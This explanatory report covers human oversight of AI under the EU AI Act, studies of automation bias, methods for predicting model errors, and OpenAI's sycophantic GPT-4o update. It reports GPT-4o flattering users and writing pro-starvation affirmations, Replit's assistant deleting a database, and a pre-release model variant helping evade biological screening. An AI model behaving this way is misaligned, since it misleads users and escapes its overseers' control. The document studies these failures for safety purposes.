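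The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. If a software company sells a CV-sorting tool to an employer, the company must build oversight measures into the tool, specify measures for the employer to carry out, or do both. The employer must follow the company's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", in the words of the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must also support these people and keep the tool's logs for at least six months. If the employer has reason to think the tool poses a risk, it must stop using the tool and alert the software company and the authorities.

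The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things that overseers must be able to do. Each one takes different knowledge of where the errors fall:

| What overseers must be able to do | What they need to know about errors |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice anomalies | Which tasks are likely to go wrong, before seeing the output |
| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on the system | Which outputs deserve extra doubt |
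| Interpret the output correctly | How often the system is right when it gives this kind of output |
| Disregard, override or reverse an output | That this particular output is wrong |
| Stop the system | That it is causing harm or failing more than expected, early enough to act |

A provider could explain the length-limited adder's limits in one sentence of the manual, but could give only a failure rate for the erratic one. An overseer could understand that rate and have full authority to override the machine, yet still not know which sums to override. Language models resemble the erratic adder in this respect, since Zhou and colleagues usually found no level of difficulty at which errors disappeared. A stop button is also of little use if an agent can delete a database before anyone presses it.

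Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. It addresses automation bias only by requiring that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether awareness is enough, because a system's design and the conditions in which people use it also cause the bias.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for instance from their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border control. If each person catches 70% of false matches and they make mistakes independently, together they catch 91%. They will catch fewer if the same lookalikes fool both.

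### The new timetable and general-purpose models

Article 14 was due to apply to the purposes in Annex III from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market by those dates only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

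Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

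The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that the rules in that chapter started to apply in August 2025, with enforcement a year later. Article 14 can cover a product that uses such a model, including a chatbot, if the product counts as high-risk, but it doesn't cover the model itself.

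Whether an all-purpose chatbot counts as high-risk depends largely on how its provider describes it. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system is high-risk if the provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. A deployer that uses a system for a high-risk purpose the provider excluded may take on the provider's duties.

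The law firm DLA Piper (2026) places more of the responsibility on users. It argues that they determine the purpose of such a tool and may therefore become providers. On either reading, if an employer uses a chatbot to rank job applicants against the maker's stated limits, the employer could become responsible for ensuring that people can oversee a model it didn't build. The guidelines are a non-binding draft, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

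### Trials of people checking AI advice

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of resulting error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a recruiter rejects a good candidate because the tool gave a low score. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem the tool didn't flag, such as a forged qualification.

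*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that tested whether training protects doctors from such errors. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, and they worked through six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult diagnostic advice from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. One group got the advice unaltered, while the other got advice with serious errors deliberately added to three of the six cases.

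Physicians given the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, scores on those cases must have fallen by about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than being misled by bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include a comparison without AI. Wrong AI recommendations lowered their diagnostic accuracy below what they achieved without AI.

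People seem to resist wrong advice better when they have already formed their own judgement. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate and could change their own. The study classed each estimate as above or below 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts switched to the AI's side of that threshold. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38, and those 38 were about 7% of all assessments. The 560 include cases where the AI was right, so the rate must have been higher when it was wrong. Time pressure didn't make these harmful switches more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

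Other studies measured how many errors reviewers catch. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the planted ratings that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. They rarely changed their own ratings, whether the AI was right or wrong, so they often missed the AI's errors without adopting them.

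Not every study finds automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. The four that didn't all used experts doing tasks from their own work. Five of the nine that did used paid online participants, who had little reason to check carefully. A real-world randomised trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no detectable difference between the clinical notes of doctors whose patients had used the chatbot and the notes of other doctors. This is evidence that the doctors didn't copy the chatbot's output wholesale. But the trial looked for systematic differences between groups of notes, so it could easily miss an occasional wrong suggestion that a doctor accepted.

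### A review budget

In most of these experiments, people looked at every output, and a large share of the outputs were wrong. Overseers at work often have too many outputs to check, and only a small share are wrong. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong. The overseers have time to check 1,000, and they catch 70% of the errors they see.

If the outputs that overseers check contain 80% of the errors, the overseers see 160 errors and catch 112. If errors are spread evenly, the tenth of the outputs they check contains 20 errors, and they catch 14. The table adds a middle case, with a confidence score about as good as GPT-4o mini's in Steyvers and colleagues' study (an AUROC of about 0.79). Such a score might flag 2,400 outputs containing 160 errors, but the overseers have time to check only 1,000 of those outputs.

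| Where the errors are | Errors among the 1,000 checked | Caught at 70% | Caught at 44%, as in *EduPanel* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% in the checked tenth | 160 | 112 | 70 |
| 80% in 2,400 flagged outputs | 67 | 47 | 29 |
| Spread evenly | 20 | 14 | 9 |

Better checkers can't make up for a missing signal. If the errors were spread evenly, even perfect checkers would catch only 20, compared with the 70 that mediocre checkers catch with a good signal. To catch 112 errors without a signal, the overseers would have to check 8,000 outputs.

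False alarms add to the difficulty. If checkers wrongly object to 10% of correct outputs, those who look in the right tenth catch 112 errors and raise 84 false alarms. Those who check at random catch 14 errors and raise 98 false alarms, or seven for every error caught. An employer might reasonably conclude that the random checkers' objections are seldom worth acting on.

### The case that mandatory review gives false assurance

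In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government. Green argued that people are unable to do the checking these policies expect, and that the promise of oversight makes faulty algorithms look acceptable. Vendors and agencies can then blame the person who was supposed to catch a mistake instead of taking responsibility for the algorithm.

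This could happen under the review budget. If errors are evenly spread, 186 of the 200 get through, yet the organisation can truthfully say that trained staff with the power to override the system review its work. If one of those errors harms somebody, the reviewer who approved it is the easiest person to blame. Time pressure makes this worse. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Green's later remark to the *Financial Times* that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

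Green's survey predates the widespread use of chatbots, but similar failures have occurred with language models. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a court filing that cited nonexistent cases. Neither the lawyer who filed it nor the trial court noticed, and the court relied on the invented cases in an order that an appeal court later set aside. The same paper reports that 1.47% of AI-written clinical summaries contained hallucinations. At that rate, a doctor who reads 20 summaries a day would come across one every three or four days, and the dozens of sound summaries in between would encourage the doctor to trust them.

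A human reviewer may also add less than people assume when the AI is strong. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors who worked with an AI made better diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources, but showed no clear advantage over the AI alone. A doctor is still needed to examine the patient and take responsibility for the treatment, but the trial weakens the assumption that adding a person always makes the result safer.

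Green's claim that people can't do the job of oversight is too strong given the newer evidence. The experts in *EduPanel* caught nearly half of the planted errors, and cardiologists working with Google's AMIE usually caught its clinically significant errors. The evidence better supports the claim that the share of errors people catch varies greatly with the conditions, and that a law that only requires someone to be in place doesn't guarantee the right conditions.

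### Conditions under which review works

Article 26 already covers some of these conditions by requiring that overseers have competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't mention time, but it would be hard to argue that an employer supports reviewers by giving them ten seconds per case. Training alone isn't enough, because the flawed advice lowered the scores of the physicians in Pakistan even though they had 20 hours of training and more than 12 minutes per case.

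Showing users where to look may help more. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. The trial shared half of its design with the Pakistan study but made a different comparison. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a rating for each case, shown as a number and a traffic light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families.

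Physicians who saw the ratings scored 7.6 points higher. The uncertainty range is wide, from 1.4 to 13.9 points, and the trial can't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the general accuracy figure. The result is still more encouraging than Villavicencio and colleagues' finding that uncertainty displays didn't make laypeople more accurate. One likely reason for the difference is that a physician who doubts a diagnosis can work out a better one. Another is that the ratings came from other models, which may not make the same mistakes as the model giving the advice. An assessor, which is a separate predictor of a model's success on each task, could provide a similar signal.

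*Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people over-rely on AI less when they have to decide before they see its recommendation. It also notes that explanations reduce over-reliance only when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem. A person who decides first does the whole task, so the AI saves little time. Deciding first therefore makes more sense for a cancer diagnosis than for thousands of routine letters.

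### Alternatives to relying on a reviewer

One alternative is to limit what organisations may use AI for. The AI Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. A ban protects people without anyone needing to spot individual errors, but it also discards every correct output. In the review budget, that would mean losing 9,800 right answers to avoid 200 wrong ones. This may be worthwhile if one error could be catastrophic, but a ban is a crude measure for a system whose errors are mostly minor. Limits on general-purpose chatbots are also hard to enforce, because people can enter a recipe request or a pile of job applications in the same text box.

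Green proposes that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, with public review before they adopt it. An organisation could collect such evidence by planting known errors in its reviewers' normal workload and counting how many they catch. This would replace the assumption that reviewers catch 70% of errors with a rough measurement, since catching 35 of 50 planted errors is compatible with a true rate from about 56% to 81%. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones, and the organisation would have to repeat the test when the developer changes the model.

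Another objection to requiring companies to test reviewers is the cost. EU lawmakers have recently been easing such burdens. The Digital Omnibus weakened a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI, partly because lawmakers thought it was too burdensome for smaller firms. Companies now have to take measures to support their staff's learning. A testing requirement would add to companies' burdens, though lawmakers could limit it to the uses where errors do most harm.

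Automatic checks can cover every output. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 errors, and together they caught 93. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which largely determine how useful such a check would be. If a checker caught 71% of the 200 errors in the review budget and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct outputs, it would flag 1,122 outputs, 142 of them wrong. The overseers could check 1,000 of these and would catch about 89 errors, compared with 14 without the checker.

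The main weakness of such checkers is that they often miss omissions. In Litvak's test, the seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found the same weakness when language models checked clinical notes, and none of the five kinds of remedy it tried made detection good enough to use. Physicians reviewing patient messages also missed many omissions, but no more often than other errors.

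People and AI reviewers also look for different things. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) studied reviews of the instruction files that programmers write for coding agents, and found that AI reviewers commented more on formatting, while people commented more on missing, untrue or outdated content. Researchers had three AI reviewers examine changes on which people had raised 1,912 concerns, and the best reproduced only 3.9% of those concerns. The scoring was strict, and an AI reviewer could have raised other valid concerns, but the result is a reason not to substitute an automatic check for a human one.

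Organisations can use both, as long as people also check some outputs the AI hasn't flagged. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for payments in SNAP, the American food-aid programme. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, reviewing flagged cases alone met the target in 17 jurisdictions. Adding ordinary review met it in 25, because reviewers could also find errors in cases the AI had passed. In the review budget, setting aside 100 of the 1,000 checks for randomly chosen outputs would reduce the errors caught from 112 to about 101, but over several batches it would give overseers a chance to notice if errors had started to appear in outputs the signal would have led them to skip.

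## Predicting success on a single task: the ADeLe method

Overseers with limited time need to know where errors are likely, and a model's stated confidence is often too weak a guide. An assessor, which predicts a model's success on each task, could do better. It can make its estimate before the model produces any output, so it can also help people decide whether to use the model at all.

How hard a question looks to people gives a rough forecast of whether a model will answer it correctly, but a single rating can't show whether the difficulty lies in the logic, the specialist knowledge or the length. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues rated tasks on 18 separate demands and compared these ratings with a model's results on other tasks in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025; published in *Nature* in April 2026). They call the method ADeLe, short for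 "annotated demand levels". Its predictions separated successes from failures well on familiar kinds of task, but less well on unseen benchmarks.

### Rating what a task demands

The researchers wrote a rubric for each demand, which describes levels from 0 to "5 or above" and gives three example questions for each level:

| Kind of demand | Rubrics | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking and language | 11 | Logical reasoning, verbal comprehension, knowing what one doesn't know |
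| Knowledge | 5 | Applied sciences such as medicine, everyday facts |
| Other sources of difficulty | 2 | How unusual the task is, how long it takes |

The last two are included because a model may solve a familiar task from memory, and because ten easy additions in one question give it ten chances to make a mistake without requiring more skill at arithmetic. A 19th number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

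Each level is meant to be about ten times as demanding as the one below. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues explain that at level l, a group of 10^l people should have a 95% chance of including at least one who succeeds. By that definition, about 26% of people would succeed at level 1, 3% at level 2 and 0.3% at level 3.

OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing nearly 290,000 ratings. Five people rated a sample of questions and reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect and 0.7 usually counts as good.

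The ratings showed that many benchmarks test other abilities besides the ones their designers claim. For instance, a set of civil-service exam questions meant to measure logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on several other abilities, so a low score may have little to do with logic.

### From test results to an ability profile

To profile a model, the researchers ran it on all the questions and looked at one demand at a time. For level 3 of natural-science knowledge, for example, they kept only questions rated 3 on that demand and no higher than 3 on any other, so that another demand was less likely to explain a failure. They did the same at each level and fitted a falling S-shaped curve to the success rates. The model's ability on a demand is the level at which its chance of success is 50%, and its profile consists of its abilities on all 18 demands.

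Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge and got 62% of the relevant questions right. If a tester added 500 copies of every level-5 question to the test, the model's accuracy would drop below 40%, but its success rate at each level and its ability would stay the same.

A model with an ability of 4.3 fails half the time on tasks at level 4.3, so it isn't safe to use up to that level. On a curve of standard steepness, the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(a − d)), where a is the ability and d the demand. A 95% chance then requires a demand about three levels below the ability. Some measured curves are flatter, and those for weak models start well below 100% even at level 0.

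Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Larger models had more knowledge, though the gain from the second-largest model in a family to the largest was small. Reasoning models did better at logic and mathematics, as expected, and also at picking out relevant information and working out what people think. The last result is less certain because it rests on only about 300 questions.

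### One question from start to finish

One of the rated questions is a medical question about a 58-year-old man. It needs expert knowledge but not much else. Suppose a hospital wants to give it to a model with an ability of 4 in applied sciences, 4.3 in natural sciences and 5 in everything else. These abilities are invented, apart from the 4.3, which is Llama 3.1 405B's. The curve of standard steepness gives a chance of success for each demand taken alone:

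| Demand | Level | Model's ability | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied sciences, including medicine | 5 | 4 | 27% |
| Natural sciences | 4 | 4.3 | 57% |
| Verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, unusualness | 3 | 5 | 88% |
| Six others, including quantitative reasoning | 2 | 5 | 95% |
| Seven others, including spatial reasoning | 0 or 1 | 5 | 98–99% |

The supplement gives a formula for combining these figures with the chance of a lucky guess:

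S = ((x₁^r + x₂^r + … + x₁₉^r) / 19)^(1/r)

With r = 1, this is an ordinary average. Zhou and colleagues found that r = 0.25 best separated successes from failures, because it gives more weight to the lowest values, and a model that lacks one essential ability will probably fail even if its other abilities are strong. If the question has no answer options to guess from, the ordinary average is 85%, while r = 0.25 gives 70%.

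What the hospital should do with a 70% chance depends on the costs. Suppose a right answer saves a doctor 10 minutes, checking an answer takes 4 minutes, and a wrong answer that nobody catches does as much harm as losing 90 minutes. Declining to use the model gains and loses nothing. If checking catches every error, the average number of minutes gained is:

| Predicted chance of success | Accept unchecked | Check the answer | Best choice |
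|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −60 | −1 | Decline |
| 70% | −20 | +3 | Check |
| 98% | +8 | +5.8 | Accept |

The hospital should decline when the predicted chance of success is below 40%, check between 40% and about 96%, and accept above that. The right choice also depends on how well its doctors catch errors. If they catch only 70% of them, checking the case with a 70% chance of success loses about 5 minutes on average, so the hospital should decline.

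The breakdown also shows the likely problem, which here is medical knowledge. Giving the model a relevant reference text might therefore help more than asking it to reason for longer.

The formula is too crude for a decision like this. When an answer can't be guessed, the predicted chance of success never exceeds 81%, even for a model with unlimited abilities, so someone relying on the formula would never accept such an answer unchecked. The formula ranks tasks reasonably well, but an assessor trained on the model's actual results gives much more accurate percentages. For GPT-4o, the average gap between predicted and actual success was about 13 percentage points with the formula and 1.4 with a trained assessor.

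### Familiar tasks, new tasks and new benchmarks

The researchers trained three kinds of assessor for each model. The first, their own, is a random forest that uses only the 19 numbers. It is a collection of decision trees that sort questions by their ratings, for example by whether the medical knowledge required is above level 3. The second is a random forest that uses text embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the words in a question. The third is Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model that they fine-tuned to predict success from the text of the question.

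They tested each assessor on questions it had not seen. Some came from familiar tasks, and others came from tasks or whole benchmarks left out of the training data. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, with the calibration error in brackets. The averages give more weight to the more accurate of the 15 models.

| Questions from | Demand ratings | Text embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
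| Familiar tasks | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.840 (0.043) |
| New tasks | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.788 (0.075) |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 (0.037) | 0.480 (0.114) | 0.692 (0.121) |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned model ranked questions as well as the demand ratings did but was less well calibrated. Training it took 300 hours on one graphics processor, whereas training the demand-based assessor took four seconds on a laptop chip once the ratings existed. On new benchmarks, the embeddings did slightly worse than chance, probably because they reflected words associated with success in the training benchmarks but not elsewhere.

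*ADeLe*, a summary of the study by Microsoft, one of the institutions behind it, reports "approximately 88% accuracy" for models such as GPT-4o. This figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which measures how well the predictions ranked the questions, not how many predictions were correct. The AUROC was 0.85 on new tasks and 0.83 on new benchmarks.

The strongest model in the study, OpenAI's o1, was harder to predict. The AUROC for predicting its success from demand ratings fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. The fine-tuned model scored 0.70 on those benchmarks, so the demand ratings had almost no advantage in ranking. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a lack of very hard questions and gaps in the combinations of demands that the training data covers. They expect broader data to make predictions as accurate on new benchmarks as on familiar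 ones, but they haven't tested this.

Much simpler predictors also did well. When GPT-4o rated each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, that rating alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.73 on familiar tasks and about 0.70 on both new tasks and new benchmarks. The full set of ratings therefore adds about 0.11 on familiar tasks but only 0.05 on new benchmarks, where overseers most need help. Another assessor, which used only how unusual, long and guessable each question was, reached 0.74 on familiar tasks. Success is thus partly predictable from the way people write test questions, and real requests may not share those features.

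### Errors that no predictor could foresee

Better information, such as finer ratings for very hard tasks, would remove some of the remaining error. The supplement describes other sources of unpredictability as irreducible, including lucky guesses, memorised test questions, randomness in the model's output and sensitivity to wording.

Guessing alone can lower the highest achievable AUROC. Suppose a model reliably answers 40 questions correctly and guesses on another 40, each with four options. It will get about 10 of the guesses right. A perfect predictor would assign a 100% chance of success to each of the first 40 questions and 25% to each of the others, but it couldn't tell which guesses would be right, so its AUROC would be about 0.90. An assessor that scores 0.84 on this test is therefore about 0.06 below the best possible score, rather than 0.16 below.

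People can control some of the items on the list. Testers can replace multiple-choice questions with open ones, and developers can make output repeatable. Two wordings of the same question usually get the same demand ratings, so this assessor can't predict that a model will succeed on one and fail on the other. A predictor that used the exact wording might be able to.

Mistakes in the grading and the ratings also lower the measured results. If a grader marks a right answer as wrong, a correct prediction of success counts as an error. Zhou and colleagues conclude that their figures understate how predictable the models are, and they expect the figures to rise as language models get better at grading and rating.

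### Scoring a model and its assessor together

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more direct measure of how many tasks a user can safely hand over, which an AUROC doesn't show. The benchmark scores a model and an assessor as a pair. The user sets the highest error rate they can tolerate, and the assessor rejects the tasks that look riskiest. The pair scores better if it can stay within that limit while rejecting fewer tasks. The accepted tasks form a safe operating region.

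On this measure, a less accurate model can be the better choice. Suppose two models each attempt 1,000 tasks. Model A gets 90% right, but its assessor gives every task the same 90% chance of success. Model B gets 80% right, but its assessor can identify 700 tasks on which the model makes only 14 errors. The other 186 errors fall among the remaining 300 tasks.

| Highest tolerable error rate | Tasks rejected, model A | Tasks rejected, model B |
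|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 193 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 264 |
| 2% | 1,000 | 300 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Model A is the better choice for a user who accepts a 10% error rate. If the limit is 5%, model A is unusable without checks, while model B can handle 736 tasks.

The ADeLe results suggest that this could happen with real models. o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o 71%, but GPT-4o was more predictable on new benchmarks. If the assessor's scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a 5% limit would leave about 28% of tasks for GPT-4o and 21% for o1. At 10%, o1 would be ahead, with 69% against 53%. These estimates are rough because the scores may not follow such curves.

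A model with a poor result on PredictaBoard may still be predictable, because a better assessor might find a pattern that the current one misses. Pacchiardi and colleagues tested then-current models with only baseline assessors, and they hope the benchmark will encourage people to build better assessors.

### Relying on a language model's ratings

Any blind spots in GPT-4o could affect every rating, so the researchers repeated the work with other raters. With DeepSeek-V3, the AUROC on familiar tasks was 0.835, almost the same as with GPT-4o, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.803. GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models whichever rater they used, so its predictability doesn't come from having rated the questions itself.

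Different language models may still share a blind spot, and people may have it too, so agreement with people doesn't rule it out. The altered puzzles that Malek and colleagues used would be a good test. Their answers are obvious, so a competent rater would presumably rate their reasoning demand lower than that of the famous originals, and the assessor would then predict more successes. But GPT-4o did far worse on the altered versions. The rating for how unusual a task is might capture some of this effect, because the altered versions are less likely to appear in textbooks.

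### Exam questions, real requests and long tasks

Most of the 20 benchmarks consist of questions with a single right answer, and many are multiple choice. People also ask models to draft letters, plan trips or explain a contract, often without giving all the details. Few benchmark questions demand much skill in verbal expression or in understanding other people. A company's own requests could therefore differ from the training data more than the benchmarks differ from each other. If so, the results for new benchmarks may overstate how accurate the predictions would be for those requests. The company could check by having staff grade a few hundred of the model's answers to real requests and comparing the grades with the predictions.

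Success on long agent tasks is also harder to predict because small errors in estimating each step compound. An agent that has a 99% chance of succeeding at each of 50 steps completes the whole task 61% of the time, but at 98% per step this falls to 36%. An assessor that is wrong by one percentage point on each step can therefore be off by 25 points on the whole task. Rating the task as a whole avoids this compounding, but the rater has to guess which obstacles the agent will meet. Zhou and colleagues included few tasks that require an agent to interact with its surroundings or adapt its decisions.

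An ability profile also describes what a system can do but not what it tends to do. Replit's coding assistant, for example, deleted a database, but not because the task was too hard for it. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, an essay by one of the study's co-authors, suggests extending the method to such tendencies, which could help test whether systems stay within their instructions.

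### Profiles that go out of date

Each profile describes one version of a model, so a new release needs a new profile. The demand ratings can be reused, so the update takes fairly little work. A tester runs the new model on the same questions and then trains a new assessor, which takes seconds. Testers can also use a reduced set of 6,179 questions, which gives nearly the same profiles.

A more serious problem is that models are becoming too capable for the scale. Few questions are harder than level 5, and the best models in the study succeeded on many questions at that level. When a model rarely fails on the test, an assessor has few failures to learn from. The researchers propose a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10, along with harder questions.

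The published profiles don't cover the newest models. In May 2026, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's project website, *ADeLe v1.0*, still showed only the original 15 models and invited other researchers to submit results. Microsoft reports in its summary that GPT-5 improved at logic, mathematics and interpreting what users want, but that model dates from 2025. These results therefore don't show how well the method predicts the performance of the strongest models of late 2026.

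### The NeurIPS 2026 competition

A public contest now tests prediction on newer systems. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026*, teams submit a program that estimates the probability that an AI system will answer a question correctly, without running the system. All the test questions come from benchmarks that the organisers kept out of the training data, which was the hardest case for ADeLe. The same model counts as two systems if it runs in two pieces of agent software.

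The program can also learn from a few results. For each pairing of a system with a benchmark, the organisers score its predictions after it has seen 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 outcomes. They combine the six Brier scores (B), for which lower is better, as follows:

final score = 0.1 × B₀ + 0.2 × (B₁ + B₃ + B₇ + B₁₅) + 0.1 × B₃₁

In the organisers' example, the Brier score improves from 0.22 with no outcomes to 0.09 with 31 outcomes, and the final score is 0.14. A program that always predicted 50% would score 0.25.

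A hospital or school might be in a similar position, able to check only a few dozen outputs before deciding how to use a system. Thirty-one results alone give only a rough estimate of how reliable a system is. If it got 25 right, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 90%. The contest measures how much more a program can infer from those results by combining them with information about the system and the questions.

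Stanford AIMS Lab had posted no results by late October 2026. The winning score will need careful interpretation, because a Brier score depends on the systems being predicted as well as the predictor. If a system is right 95% of the time, a program that always predicts 95% scores about 0.05 without identifying any errors. If an agent succeeds on half its runs at every task, no program could expect to score better than 0.25.

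## Predicting a new model's behaviour before release: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

An assessor is trained on the results of one version of a model, so its predictions may fail when the developer changes that model. Users' expectations, formed with the old version, may fail too. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It had done well in most of OpenAI's tests, but the company withdrew it within days.

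### How training made GPT-4o too agreeable

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a pattern in which a model pursues human approval, often by being overly flattering or agreeable. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a case Bloomberg reported, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI trains a model by rewarding its responses according to several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

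The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9:

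| Weight of the main signal | Honest reply | Flattering reply | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.76 | 0.58 | Honesty |
| 60% | 0.72 | 0.66 | Honesty |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.74 | Flattery |

If two changes each lower the main reward signal's weight by 20 points, a developer who tests them separately sees no problem, but the two together reward flattery.

### Why OpenAI released it anyway

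Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automatic tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, yet none of the tests the company used to decide on a release measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' positive reaction than to the testers' doubts and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

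The user trial was a weak check on this update because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also the basis of the new reward signal. A model trained to earn good ratings should do well in such a trial, whether or not its answers are good for the people rating them.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night, to reduce the harm quickly, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

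OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as grounds for blocking a release even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. OpenAI hadn't announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future and explain their known limitations.

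### How an update invalidates what users know

Suppose people show ChatGPT their business plans, half of which are sound. The old version approves 90% of the sound plans and 30% of the bad ones, so a plan it approves has a 75% chance of being sound. The new version approves 95% of the sound plans and 80% of the bad ones, which lowers that chance to 54%. Approval now barely raises the chance that a plan is sound, but users who haven't heard about the update will go on treating it as good evidence.

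An update can lead users to accept more wrong answers even if it makes the model more accurate. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 tasks right, all of a kind the user recognises and accepts without checking. An update halves the total errors from 200 to 100, but 40 of those 100 are on the 800 familiar tasks. The user, still not checking those tasks, now accepts 40 wrong answers instead of none.

Recent models also lose good behaviour between versions. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that, with OpenAI's separate safety filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening, unlike earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra in the same conditions. Variants with the full safeguards refused throughout. SecureBio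 told OpenAI, which supplied a new variant that refused every such request. The testers caught this regression because they already had a test for it, whereas OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in 2025.

### Why small tests miss rare outputs

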